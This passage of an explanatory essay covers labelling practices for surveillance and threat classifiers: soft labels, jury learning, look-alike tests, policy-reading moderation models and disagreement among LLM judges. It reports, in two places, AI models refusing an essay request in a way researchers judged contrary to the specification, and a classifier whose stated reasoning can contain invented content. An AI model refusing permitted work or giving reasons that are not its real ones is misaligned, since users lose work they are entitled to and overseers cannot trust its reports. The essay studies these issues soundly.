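In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. The verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom (Putman, 2026, *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*), so it doesn't settle whether an honest account of the travel pattern would have justified the stop. Judges have also disagreed on whether police need a warrant to search plate records. In October 2026 *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's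 Fourth Amendment rights* (Reason, 2026) reported a ruling against the police, while *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reported one in San Jose's favour under California's constitution.

Schott's case is unusual because he had a dashboard camera and lawyers from the Institute for Justice, a non-profit firm. Courts more often review a stop when the police found something and the defendant wants the evidence excluded. Drivers released after a fruitless search rarely have enough reason to sue, so judges mostly see cases in which the officer's suspicion turned out to be right.

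Giving reasons can also become a formality. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge examined the records of 4.4 million street stops, for which officers had ticked their reasons on a checklist. In 88% of the stops, the police took no further action. Officers had ticked "furtive movements" on 42% of the forms, and when asked in court what that meant, one officer's answer included "acting a little suspicious". Under that definition, an officer could justify suspecting someone by recording that the person had acted suspiciously.

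Officers would find it harder to change their reasons after a stop if they had to write them down beforehand. If the officers who sent the tip about Schott had been required to log his journey and explain why it worried them, the deputy could not so easily have cited a drifting truck as the reason for the stop. Such logs would also show how many drivers the police flagged, searched and released, which no court case does.

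## Labelling methods that record context and disagreement

A training label such as "suspicious" usually does not record what the annotator saw, what the camera missed or whether another annotator disagreed. Several methods keep more of this information, but each deals with only some of the ways a label can go wrong.

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of annotation problems, shown here with examples from surveillance.

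| Source | Example | Remedies they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired annotator marks a hug as a fight | Retrain, advise or filter out annotators |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not say whether a fight includes its aftermath | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Impossibility | The footage does not show who owns a box | Re-process the data or filter it out |
| Subjectivity | Annotators differ over whether unease justifies a call to the police | Improve the instructions or categories |
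| Identity | A project wants residents' opinions but a language model supplies them | Filter out annotators |

Low agreement alone is not enough to identify the source of the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated every case of low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Withholding pay can't help if the footage lacks the answer. One simple check is to ask the same person the same question again later. Someone who changes their answer may have been careless or guessing, while two people who disagree and each repeat their answer probably have different standards. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research report such a check.

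### Recording acts separately from the decision

One method is to ask annotators only about acts, let them answer "cannot be determined from this footage", and leave the judgement to a named person who can find out more. The UCF-Crime burglary clip of a man who fails to unlock a door could produce this record:

| Question | Who answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did he try to open the door? | Annotator | Yes, several times |
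| Did he get in? | Annotator | No |
| Was he allowed in? | Annotator | Cannot be determined from this footage |
| Should anyone respond? | A reviewer who can phone the resident | A decision, with a name and a reason |

The first two questions need precise definitions. The US standards agency NIST tests software that detects activities in video. Its *ActEV 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2019) gives each activity a name, a description, and rules for when it begins and ends. "Open trunk", for example, begins when the car's boot lid starts to move and ends when it stops. Rules like these would have prevented much of the disagreement over when UCF-Crime's events end.

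Annotators also need to know how much they may infer. NIST's *TRECVid 2009 Event Annotation Guidelines* (2009) let them label an event they could not fully see if, on a reasonable interpretation, it must have occurred. *MEVA* (2020), which describes a large surveillance dataset, instead requires "pixel evidence and not human interpretation". Suppose a woman carries a bag behind a pillar and comes out without it. Under NIST's rule, an annotator could record that she put the bag down, but a strict reading of MEVA's rule would probably not allow it. Neither rule would help an annotator decide whether the man at the door was allowed in.

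To limit the cost, MEVA's builders had a trained outside team label the clips and their own experts check the results. They chose this over having several people label each clip separately because it let them cover more footage. But checking produces one corrected label, so there are no independent answers to show where people disagree.

#### What happens to the unclear clips

An "unclear" label is useful only if it is kept during training and testing. Zhao and colleagues' home-camera test counted its 91 "vague abnormal" clips, which lacked context, as abnormal. The models could answer only "normal" or "abnormal", so they could not get credit for identifying a clip as unclear.

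Under this scoring, a model can appear more accurate because it labels more clips abnormal. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 16% of the unclear clips abnormal when given only a question, and 56% when given a set of rules and a second look. Zhao and colleagues report this increase as higher accuracy. Some of the gain may reflect better attention to real risks, but the annotators had not agreed that these clips showed any.

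A fairer test would report results for the unclear clips separately. In training, a developer could leave "cannot be determined" answers out of the loss for that question, so that they count as neither yes nor no, but the classifier would then never learn to give that answer. Making it a separate category would teach the classifier to use it, but annotators might choose it to save effort. Including some clips with known answers would reveal whether they do.

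When a model writes the descriptions, the wording of the request needs the same care. For *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, researchers told a model to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them. The model ended 91% of its descriptions by saying there were none, sometimes just after describing a gun. The researchers also used software that tagged 715 lines of speech as threats when their definition included giving orders. Many of these were ordinary commands in film dialogue, and the software tagged only 129 lines when the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence.

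Splitting the label records when a case is impossible to judge, and reduces ambiguity if the definitions are good. The reviewer's decision is still subjective, but other people can now see who made it and which facts it was based on.

### Training on the split between annotators

Where annotators disagree about the judgement itself, developers can train on the share who chose each answer, which researchers call a soft label. If three of five annotators call a clip threatening, the training target is 0.6, whereas a majority vote would make it 1. A common loss for a target t and a classifier's score q is

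ℓ = −[t ln q + (1 − t) ln(1 − q)].

| Classifier's score | Loss with target 1 | Loss with target 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

When the target is 1, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, but when the target is 0.6, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.6 and much higher at 0.99. Each training step changes the classifier's raw output in proportion to t − q, the target minus the score, so the change shrinks to zero as the score approaches the annotators' split. The remaining loss of 0.67 comes from the annotators' disagreement, and no classifier could remove it.

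*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of target on hard-to-classify photographs, politeness ratings, and pairs of sentences where annotators judged whether one followed from the other. It measured the gap between a model's probabilities and the share of annotators who chose each label, which is the part of the loss that training can remove. Soft labels reduced the gap on all three tasks. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but its results work out at 32% for the photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentence pairs, or about 20% on average. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two tasks.

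The soft-label models also tended to be more uncertain where people disagreed, but the relationship was weak. On the sentences, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' was 0.28, up from 0.13. A confident score from such a model therefore does not reliably mean that people would agree.

The main cost of recording disagreement is paying several people to label each example, though developers who already collect several votes only have to keep them. Five votes give a rough estimate of how many annotators would apply a label. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a clip threatening, a random panel of five would have exactly three members who call it threatening only about 35% of the time.

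Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested a way to train on so few votes. They showed the model one annotator's vote at a time, so over five rounds of training the clip above would count as threatening three times and not threatening twice, which keeps the average target at 0.6. With five votes per photograph, this method gave a lower average loss on held-back images than ordinary soft labels did (0.565 versus 0.586). With all the votes available, the two methods performed about equally well, and both clearly beat majority voting. The photographs showed everyday things such as animals and vehicles, so the benefit for surveillance footage is untested.

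#### A share still needs a threshold

A guard either sends a patrol or doesn't, so someone has to choose the score at which an alert goes out. At a threshold of 0.5, a soft-label classifier may give much the same answers as one trained on majority votes. The extra information in soft labels helps only if the operator handles middling scores differently, such as by asking a second person to look.

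Some online forums have worked this way. A toxicity filter for Discourse, a forum platform, has one threshold for flagging a post and another for asking the writer whether they really want to publish it. The scores come from Google's Perspective API, which will stop operating after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Forums that move to another service will need to choose their thresholds again, because a score of 0.7 from one model may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

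The share of annotators who chose a label also does not show why they disagreed. In one clip, three of five annotators may think that a man's manner justifies an alert while two do not. In another, all five may be guessing whether a man has a knife, with three guessing that he does. Both clips get a target of 0.6. Offering "cannot be determined" as an answer would distinguish them. Soft labels preserve subjective differences that a majority vote would erase, but they do not supply missing facts, and they reflect only the judgements of the kind of people on the panel.

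### Choosing whose judgement counts

A developer who thinks some people's judgement should count for more can use jury learning, a method Gordon, Patel and colleagues designed for moderating online comments (*Jury Learning*, 2022). They trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 annotators also gave details such as their race, gender and politics. The model learned to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment.

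The person running the system chooses which characteristics fill the twelve seats on a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this process 100 times and reports the median jury's result.

Jury learning's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gave everyone the same prediction. A version that used only annotators' group membership had an average error of 0.81, which suggests that much of the improvement came from learning how individuals differed from their groups. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

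Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. The original annotators were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members, and they switched an average of 13.6% of decisions from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse. Decisions changed more often on comments that the original annotators had disagreed about. The result shows that the choice of jury affects the decisions, but nobody judged whether the new decisions were better.

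Replacing one juror can change whether a comment is removed. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 1.5 from one group and 0.8 from another, and that a jury average above 1 counts as toxic. A jury of twelve with three members of the stricter group averages 0.98, so the comment stays up, but a fourth member raises the average to 1.03 and the comment is removed. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision, which would show the commenter how much the outcome depended on who was selected.

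Someone still has to choose the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can object to it. This seems to be an advantage over a majority vote, where recruitment also determines whose views count but nobody has to defend the choice.

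For the Chicago tweets, a developer using jury learning could reserve seats for community experts who understand the gang signs. But the project had only two such experts, and jury learning needs enough people in each group to draw many different juries. It also needs private information about annotators, which an attacker might recover.

Later work may reduce the amount of specialised training required. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with one task for predicting the share of annotators who chose each label and another for predicting each annotator's own label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found that language models given examples in the prompt could predict individual annotators' labels effectively. Combining those predictions into soft labels also gave competitive results.

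These methods suit tasks where people disagree because of their values or experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. In footage of possible thefts, missing facts may matter more than subjectivity. A model that predicts the judgements of twelve jurors who haven't seen the receipt can only predict their guesses about whether the person paid.

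### Scoring against several sets of labels

Developers can also leave the training labels alone and make the test more reliable. Liu and colleagues scored each detector separately against every round of new labels for the same test videos, then averaged the results:

AUC_avg = (1/R) Σ AUC(ŷ, yᵣ),

where R is the number of rounds, ŷ is the detector's scores and yᵣ is the labels from round r. Each video took an annotator about a minute, and only the abnormal test videos needed new labels, so the method is cheap.

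Averaging moved GlanceVAD from first place to third on UCF-Crime and put CLIP-TSA first, with an AUC of 91.3. The annotators also differed in how much footage they marked as abnormal. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of frames labelled abnormal. Its score was 7.5% with the original labels and 13.5% when averaged over all the rounds, so the other annotators must have marked about twice as much footage as the original ones. When more frames are labelled abnormal, any detector's average precision can rise without the detector getting better.

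Averaging reduces the influence of one careless annotator or one person's habit of marking the aftermath. It does not help when every annotator lacks the same fact, which is why Liu and colleagues had to leave three doubtful categories out of the comparison. An average can also hide that a detector matches one annotator well and another badly, so developers should also publish the score for each annotator.

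An operator still cannot predict the number of false alarms from a better AUC. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors built on ready-made image and video features. It reports a median of about 31,931 false alarms an hour when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of abnormal frames. This counts single frames, at ten frames a second, so a guard would not get that many separate alerts. But an hour contains only 36,000 frames, so the typical detector was flagging nearly all the harmless footage.

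### Testing with harmless look-alikes

A detector that has learned to recognise the settings of crimes rather than the crimes themselves should raise false alarms on ordinary footage from those settings. Liu and colleagues generated 100 clips of ordinary life in UCF-Crime settings, as described earlier, and another 67 based on MSAD.

The table shows false alarm rates at a threshold of 0.5 for five detectors published between 2021 and 2024.

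| Detector | UCF-Crime, ordinary test | UCF-Crime look-alikes | MSAD, ordinary test | MSAD look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEL | 0.5% | 56.2% | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| RTFM | 12.9% | 82.3% | 5.0% | 23.6% |
| VadCLIP | 2.4% | 44.2% | 7.7% | 86.6% |
| MGFN | 3.3% | 30.0% | 56.5% | 100% |
| UR-DMU | 1.1% | 18.0% | 13.6% | 70.0% |

Every detector did worse on the look-alikes, and none did well on both sets. UR-DMU had the lowest false-alarm rate of the five on the UCF-Crime clips but wrongly flagged 70% of the MSAD material. PEL was the best on MSAD and second worst on UCF-Crime. Operators therefore can't rely on a published ranking and should test a detector on their own premises. Such testing may be easier than generating video, because a fixed camera records harmless behaviour there all day.

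A detector that never raised an alarm would pass this test perfectly, so it should be paired with a second one. *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a test that includes abnormal footage and needs no generated clips. It compares abnormal frames only with normal frames that share a feature of the scene, such as the amount of movement. If matching frames by movement lowers the AUC, part of the original score came from telling busy scenes from quiet ones.

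Both tests reveal when a classifier relies on the wrong evidence, but they don't correct the training labels and can't distinguish two events that look identical. A clip of a resident trying the wrong key looks the same as a clip of a failed burglary, and the only fair answer for either clip is that the footage doesn't show which it is.

### Dropping the category

Developers can stop using a label that no picture could justify. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reviewed the categories for people in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. It assessed whether each word was offensive and how "imageable" it was, meaning how easily it brings a picture to mind. It concluded that at most 158 of the 2,832 categories should remain. "Bridegroom" and "scuba diver" passed both tests.

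"Suspicious person" would probably fail at least one of these tests. But the imageability test does not remove every label that goes beyond the evidence. "Burglar" easily brings to mind a mask and a sack, although a photograph of someone with both can't prove a burglary. A stricter test for surveillance would be whether a second person could confirm the label from the footage alone.

In 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* that its face-analysis service, which was already on sale, would stop predicting emotion, gender, age, smiles, hair and make-up. Sarah Bird, a manager at the company, explained the decision in a post quoted in Arteching's *Microsoft phases out AI facial recognition tool that identifies emotion*. Her reasons included privacy, the lack of agreement on what "emotions" means, and the fact that the link between expressions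 and feelings doesn't hold across regions and groups of people. Smiles and hair are much easier to see than emotions, so disagreement about definitions can't explain the whole list. Bird also cited the risk that customers would use such predictions to discriminate.

Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that Microsoft's withdrawal covered open-ended access to the technology through its programming interface, which is narrower than a promise to stop inferring emotions. The decision also did not bind others. Three years later, Yadav and Kumar published a suspicion score that used an emotion network they had trained themselves.

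Dropping a category is the only one of these methods that prevents every false alarm the category would have caused, because the software no longer makes the judgement. It also loses any correct alerts. The guards who watch the same screens will still form their own suspicions, but without labels that anyone could count or compare between groups.

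## Written definitions for AI models that judge threat and harm

A developer who wants to keep a contested category can define it in writing and have a language model apply the definition to each case. If the definition turns out to be wrong, the developer can edit it instead of relabelling thousands of training examples.

### How a policy-reading classifier works

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that judge content against a written policy and that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each model takes the policy and a piece of content, then returns a conclusion and its reasoning. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents a set-up in which the model receives the policy as standing instructions before the content, writes out its reasoning, and ends its reply with either VIOLATION or SAFE.

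A conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", according to OpenAI. It is trained only on examples that people labelled under the policy, and has to infer the definition from them.

The new method still relies partly on human labels. OpenAI developed it in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner and trained that tool by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. If a developer writes "credible threat" without explaining "credible", the model will probably interpret the word partly as those experts did.

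The models also accept only text, so another model would have to describe a doorbell clip before they could judge it. A word like "lurking" in that description would already imply that the person was suspicious.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results.

| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
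|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Larger model before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of real violations that the model catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The first column looks much worse because OpenAI gave the model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. If a model is right on each policy with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all k policies right with probability aᵏ. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, but a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and about 93% with ten.

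OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reasons from a written policy. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's recent launches. For some subjects, instead of reasoning about every item, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the slower model reads, so the slower model never compares the items they miss with the policy.

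OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers prewritten policies for the same models. Developers who use them save time on drafting but adopt OpenAI's judgements, much as researchers who reuse UCF-Crime adopt its creators' list of crimes.

### Whether models follow a changed definition

If editing the policy changes the category, a model's verdicts should change too. Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GMP* on more than 20 models, using 2,000 comments and four sets of rules. The rules for a shopping site forbade all insults, while those for an esports chat allowed most. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. The researchers suggest that models may react to offensive-sounding words even when the rules permit them.

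That explanation is plausible, but the esports rules also forbid much less, so fewer comments break them, which by itself lowers precision. Suppose a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 23% of other comments under both sets of rules. If 40% of comments break the shopping rules and 20% break the esports rules, its precision is 0.72 for shopping and 0.49 for esports, even though it follows both sets equally well. The share of permitted insults that each model flagged would be better evidence.

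The labels treated as correct are also uncertain, because three language models assigned them and human experts decided only when all three disagreed. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. It raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 on this task from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55.

A developer can test a definition by keeping the model fixed and changing only the policy, as *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) does, so that any difference in scores comes from the text. But if the new policy means something different, some of the old test labels will be wrong, and someone will have to relabel the test set even if the training data doesn't need relabelling.

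### A joke, a song lyric and a conditional threat

Meta's policy on threats for Facebook, *Violence and incitement*, covers statements or visuals "representing an intention, aspiration or call for violence against a target". It is more detailed than most definitions in surveillance datasets, but it leaves some cases unclear.

The Tennessee girl answered her friends' teasing by writing that they would kill all the Mexicans on Thursday. Meta's list of prohibited content includes threats against anyone that could lead to death, with no exception for jokes. But in the policy's introduction, Meta acknowledges that people threaten violence "in non-serious and casual ways" and says it tries to consider context. A model would label the message a violation if it followed the list, but could label it safe if it gave more weight to the introduction. X's *Violent Content* (2025) is clearer on this point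 because it allows "hyperbolic and consensual speech between friends". But a model that receives only the flagged message cannot determine that the girl was talking to friends.

After a quarrel, a man posts a song lyric about knowing where someone sleeps on a former colleague's page. The lyric mentions no method of violence, so Meta's test for coded threats applies. It requires a threat signal, such as implied knowledge of where the target lives, and a contextual signal, such as a report from the target. An acceptable post could therefore become a violation when the colleague reports it. This policy is sensible because the colleague knows more about the quarrel than a reviewer does, but it means the model needs the report as well as the post as input. X allows lyrics that express a viewpoint rather than instigate violence, so its model would need information about why the man chose that line.

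A woman writes to a neighbour, "Come to my house again and I'll break your legs." Meta's policy counts conditional statements as threats, so her message counts as one. If broken legs count as a serious injury, Meta removes the threat against a private person whether or not it is credible. It would remove the same threat against a public figure only if it were credible.

She might be defending herself, and the policy on self-defence is hard to follow. It lists threats made in self-defence under "We remove", but the conditions it attaches include a proportionate response to an immediate danger and a finding that free expression outweighs the risk. Those look like reasons to allow a threat, so a model that applied the list literally would remove the most excusable threats.

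### How often models read the same text differently

Many AI companies use written principles to train and judge their models, so researchers have begun to measure how far those principles determine a model's answers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and giving sound business advice. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

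These numbers do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the requests to be difficult. The companies also follow different principles, so some of the disagreement may reflect intended differences rather than unclear wording.

A second part of the study deals with wording more directly. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received OpenAI's complete specification and judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42.

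One disputed response was a science curriculum for a parent who wanted to leave out evolution and climate change. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude rejected it because leaving out established science conflicted with the requirement of factual accuracy. Both judges considered the accuracy rule but disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate. Adding a sentence to the specification could settle this for future cases.

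In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the written constitution that Anthropic uses for its model Claude and had five open models judge whether real chatbot responses complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Counting any dissent makes disagreement look large, because five judges who each departed from a shared answer only 13% of the time, independently of the others, would fail to be unanimous in about half of all cases.

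He and colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, for example by its literal words or by its purpose. Across the five rules tested, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges got no such instruction.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. The researchers had one model apply 12 methods of interpretation and measured its disagreement with itself by entropy:

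D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of interpretations that lead to each verdict. D is 0 when all 12 give the same verdict and about 0.41 when one differs. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that lowered D. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, the average D fell from 0.413 to 0.033, roughly equivalent to going from one differing verdict per conversation to one in every twelve conversations.

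The rewriting sometimes changed what a rule required. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the revised rule only prohibited promoting or condoning them. A pasta recipe clearly obeys the revised rule, but a strict reader could say it breaks the original because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, replacing a duty with a prohibition may explain part of the gain in agreement.

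#### Newer results

Later studies have found the same dependence on the judge. In *BMMS* (2026), three judges checked the same 40 GPT-4o responses for violations of the absolute limits in the model's own specification. They found violations in 9, 14 and 17 responses (22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5%). The sample is small, but the differences in these rates came from the judges.

Judge models can also rank responses similarly but disagree about which are good enough. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested models on ambiguous shop policies and compared how three judge models scored their adherence to the policy. In two of the comparisons, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.51, but the kappa for their scores was only 0.08 and 0.09. A company that switched judges and kept the same pass mark could get very different results.

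*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that agreement was lower on criteria that need interpretation, such as safety and cultural sensitivity. Raw agreement also looked too high when judges called nearly everything "safe", for the same reason as in the earlier kappa example with two annotators.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) suggest testing a policy on cases to find ambiguity before it goes into use. They wrote 20 university speech policies and took 20 cases from real campus disputes. One policy prohibited any "true threat", defined as a serious statement that the speaker means to attack a particular person or group unlawfully. In one case, a professor told her class that she "would kill" the football player Colin Kaepernick. Readers applying the definition have to decide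 for themselves whether she was serious.

For each policy, 30 people, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, said whether it permitted each case and, separately, whether it prohibited it. Asking both questions reveals when a policy does not reach a case at all, as with the statement that the university "values courage". The disagreement score for a case is

d = 4x(1 − x),

where x is the average judgement that the policy permits it. The score is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when they split nine to one, and 1 when they split evenly. A policy's ambiguity is the average over its cases, so it depends on which cases and which people the researchers choose.

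When language models played the raters, their ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, which is useful for a first draft but too weak to replace people. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy sounds worked much less well. For policies designed to sound precise but divide readers, or to sound vague but get consistent readings, the direct ratings were in nearly the reverse order of the disagreement scores.

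### Comparison with surveillance labels

Some of the problems with surveillance labels remain when a model applies a written policy. Meta's signals are proxies, as raised arms were at Willesden Green. A report from the target is reasonable evidence that a coded threat is serious, but a victim may be too frightened to make one. A message also does not show whether two people are friends, just as a camera did not show who owned a box.

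Agreement among models can still be mistaken for correctness. All five OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers considered this a breach of the specification, which tells models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Their reading is open to dispute because the specification also values factual accuracy, but the models' agreement is not evidence that refusing was correct.

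Faults are easier to find in a written policy than in a set of labels. Anyone with access to Meta's policy can notice the odd placement of the self-defence clause and ask Meta to fix it. Liu and colleagues had to have people rewatch the videos in UCF-Crime to find a comparable fault.

A language model can also ask for a missing fact or decline to decide, if the developer allows it. Zhang and colleagues let their judges answer "ambiguous". The set-up that ends in VIOLATION or SAFE has no such option, but a developer could add one with a sentence in the policy, while a conventional classifier would need training examples of undecidable cases. For the Tennessee message, the model could ask for the rest of the chat before anyone called the police.

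Developers can also read the model's reasons, although these may not be the real cause of the verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy it received. A developer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the stated reason for labeling a message safe is that the two people are friends, the developer can describe them as strangers and run the model again several times. If the verdict never changes, it probably did not depend on the friendship.

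### Rules, standards and precedents

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what matters, from standards, which leave more to the person judging the case. A platform could use a rule and flag every message that states an intention to kill or injure someone. Or it could use a standard and flag any message that a sensible person who knew those involved would take seriously as a threat.

The case for rules is that people can find out beforehand what will trigger an alert, and different models are more likely to give the same answer. A faulty rule also fails the same way each time, so its owner can find and correct the fault. He and colleagues add that vague law is tolerable partly because courts can review how judges interpret it, while AI systems usually have no equivalent review. But rules can misjudge borderline cases. This rule would flag the Tennessee joke and miss the song lyric,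 and anyone who knew the rule could avoid it by hinting.

The case for standards is that nobody can list in advance every way of threatening someone. A threat depends on what the speaker means and what the listener has reason to fear, and a standard lets a judge consider facts its drafters didn't foresee. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and says the company trains ChatGPT to draw lines when a conversation "starts to move toward threats". A list of banned words could not do that. But two judges can disagree about when a conversation began to turn threatening, and someone whose message was flagged may never learn which fact counted against them.

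Dong, Thorburn and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support from both sides in four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria. In a British experiment, as ambiguity rose, fewer people strongly agreed with a statement and more were neutral or only slightly in favour. The result is tentative because simulated raters scored the ambiguity, but it weakens one reason for leaving a definition vague, the hope that people with different views will accept it.

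For a category such as "threatening", combining rules with a standard seems better than using either alone. Rules can handle clear cases, a standard can cover the rest, and a collection of decided cases can show how to apply the standard. Courts similarly test reasonable suspicion against earlier decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system, CaseLaw, that keeps its precedents in an external library. When the policy changes, operators update the library without changing the models.

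There is modest evidence that examples help. When Dong, She and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, the average F1 score of six models on the changing rules rose by 0.03. The largest gain was 0.073, on the rules of a coding forum.

Precedents are probably most useful in pairs that differ by one fact. One entry could record the Tennessee message as a joke in a private chat between friends. The other could record the same message sent to a Mexican classmate, which should go to a person for review. Each entry needs to state the reason for the decision, or a model could infer that the decision depended on the length of the chat.

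A library like this also has to be updated when the policy changes. If Meta stopped requiring a report from the target before acting on a coded threat, every lyric it had allowed for lack of a report would become a misleading example. Someone would have to decide those cases again, or the model would receive precedents that contradict the policy.
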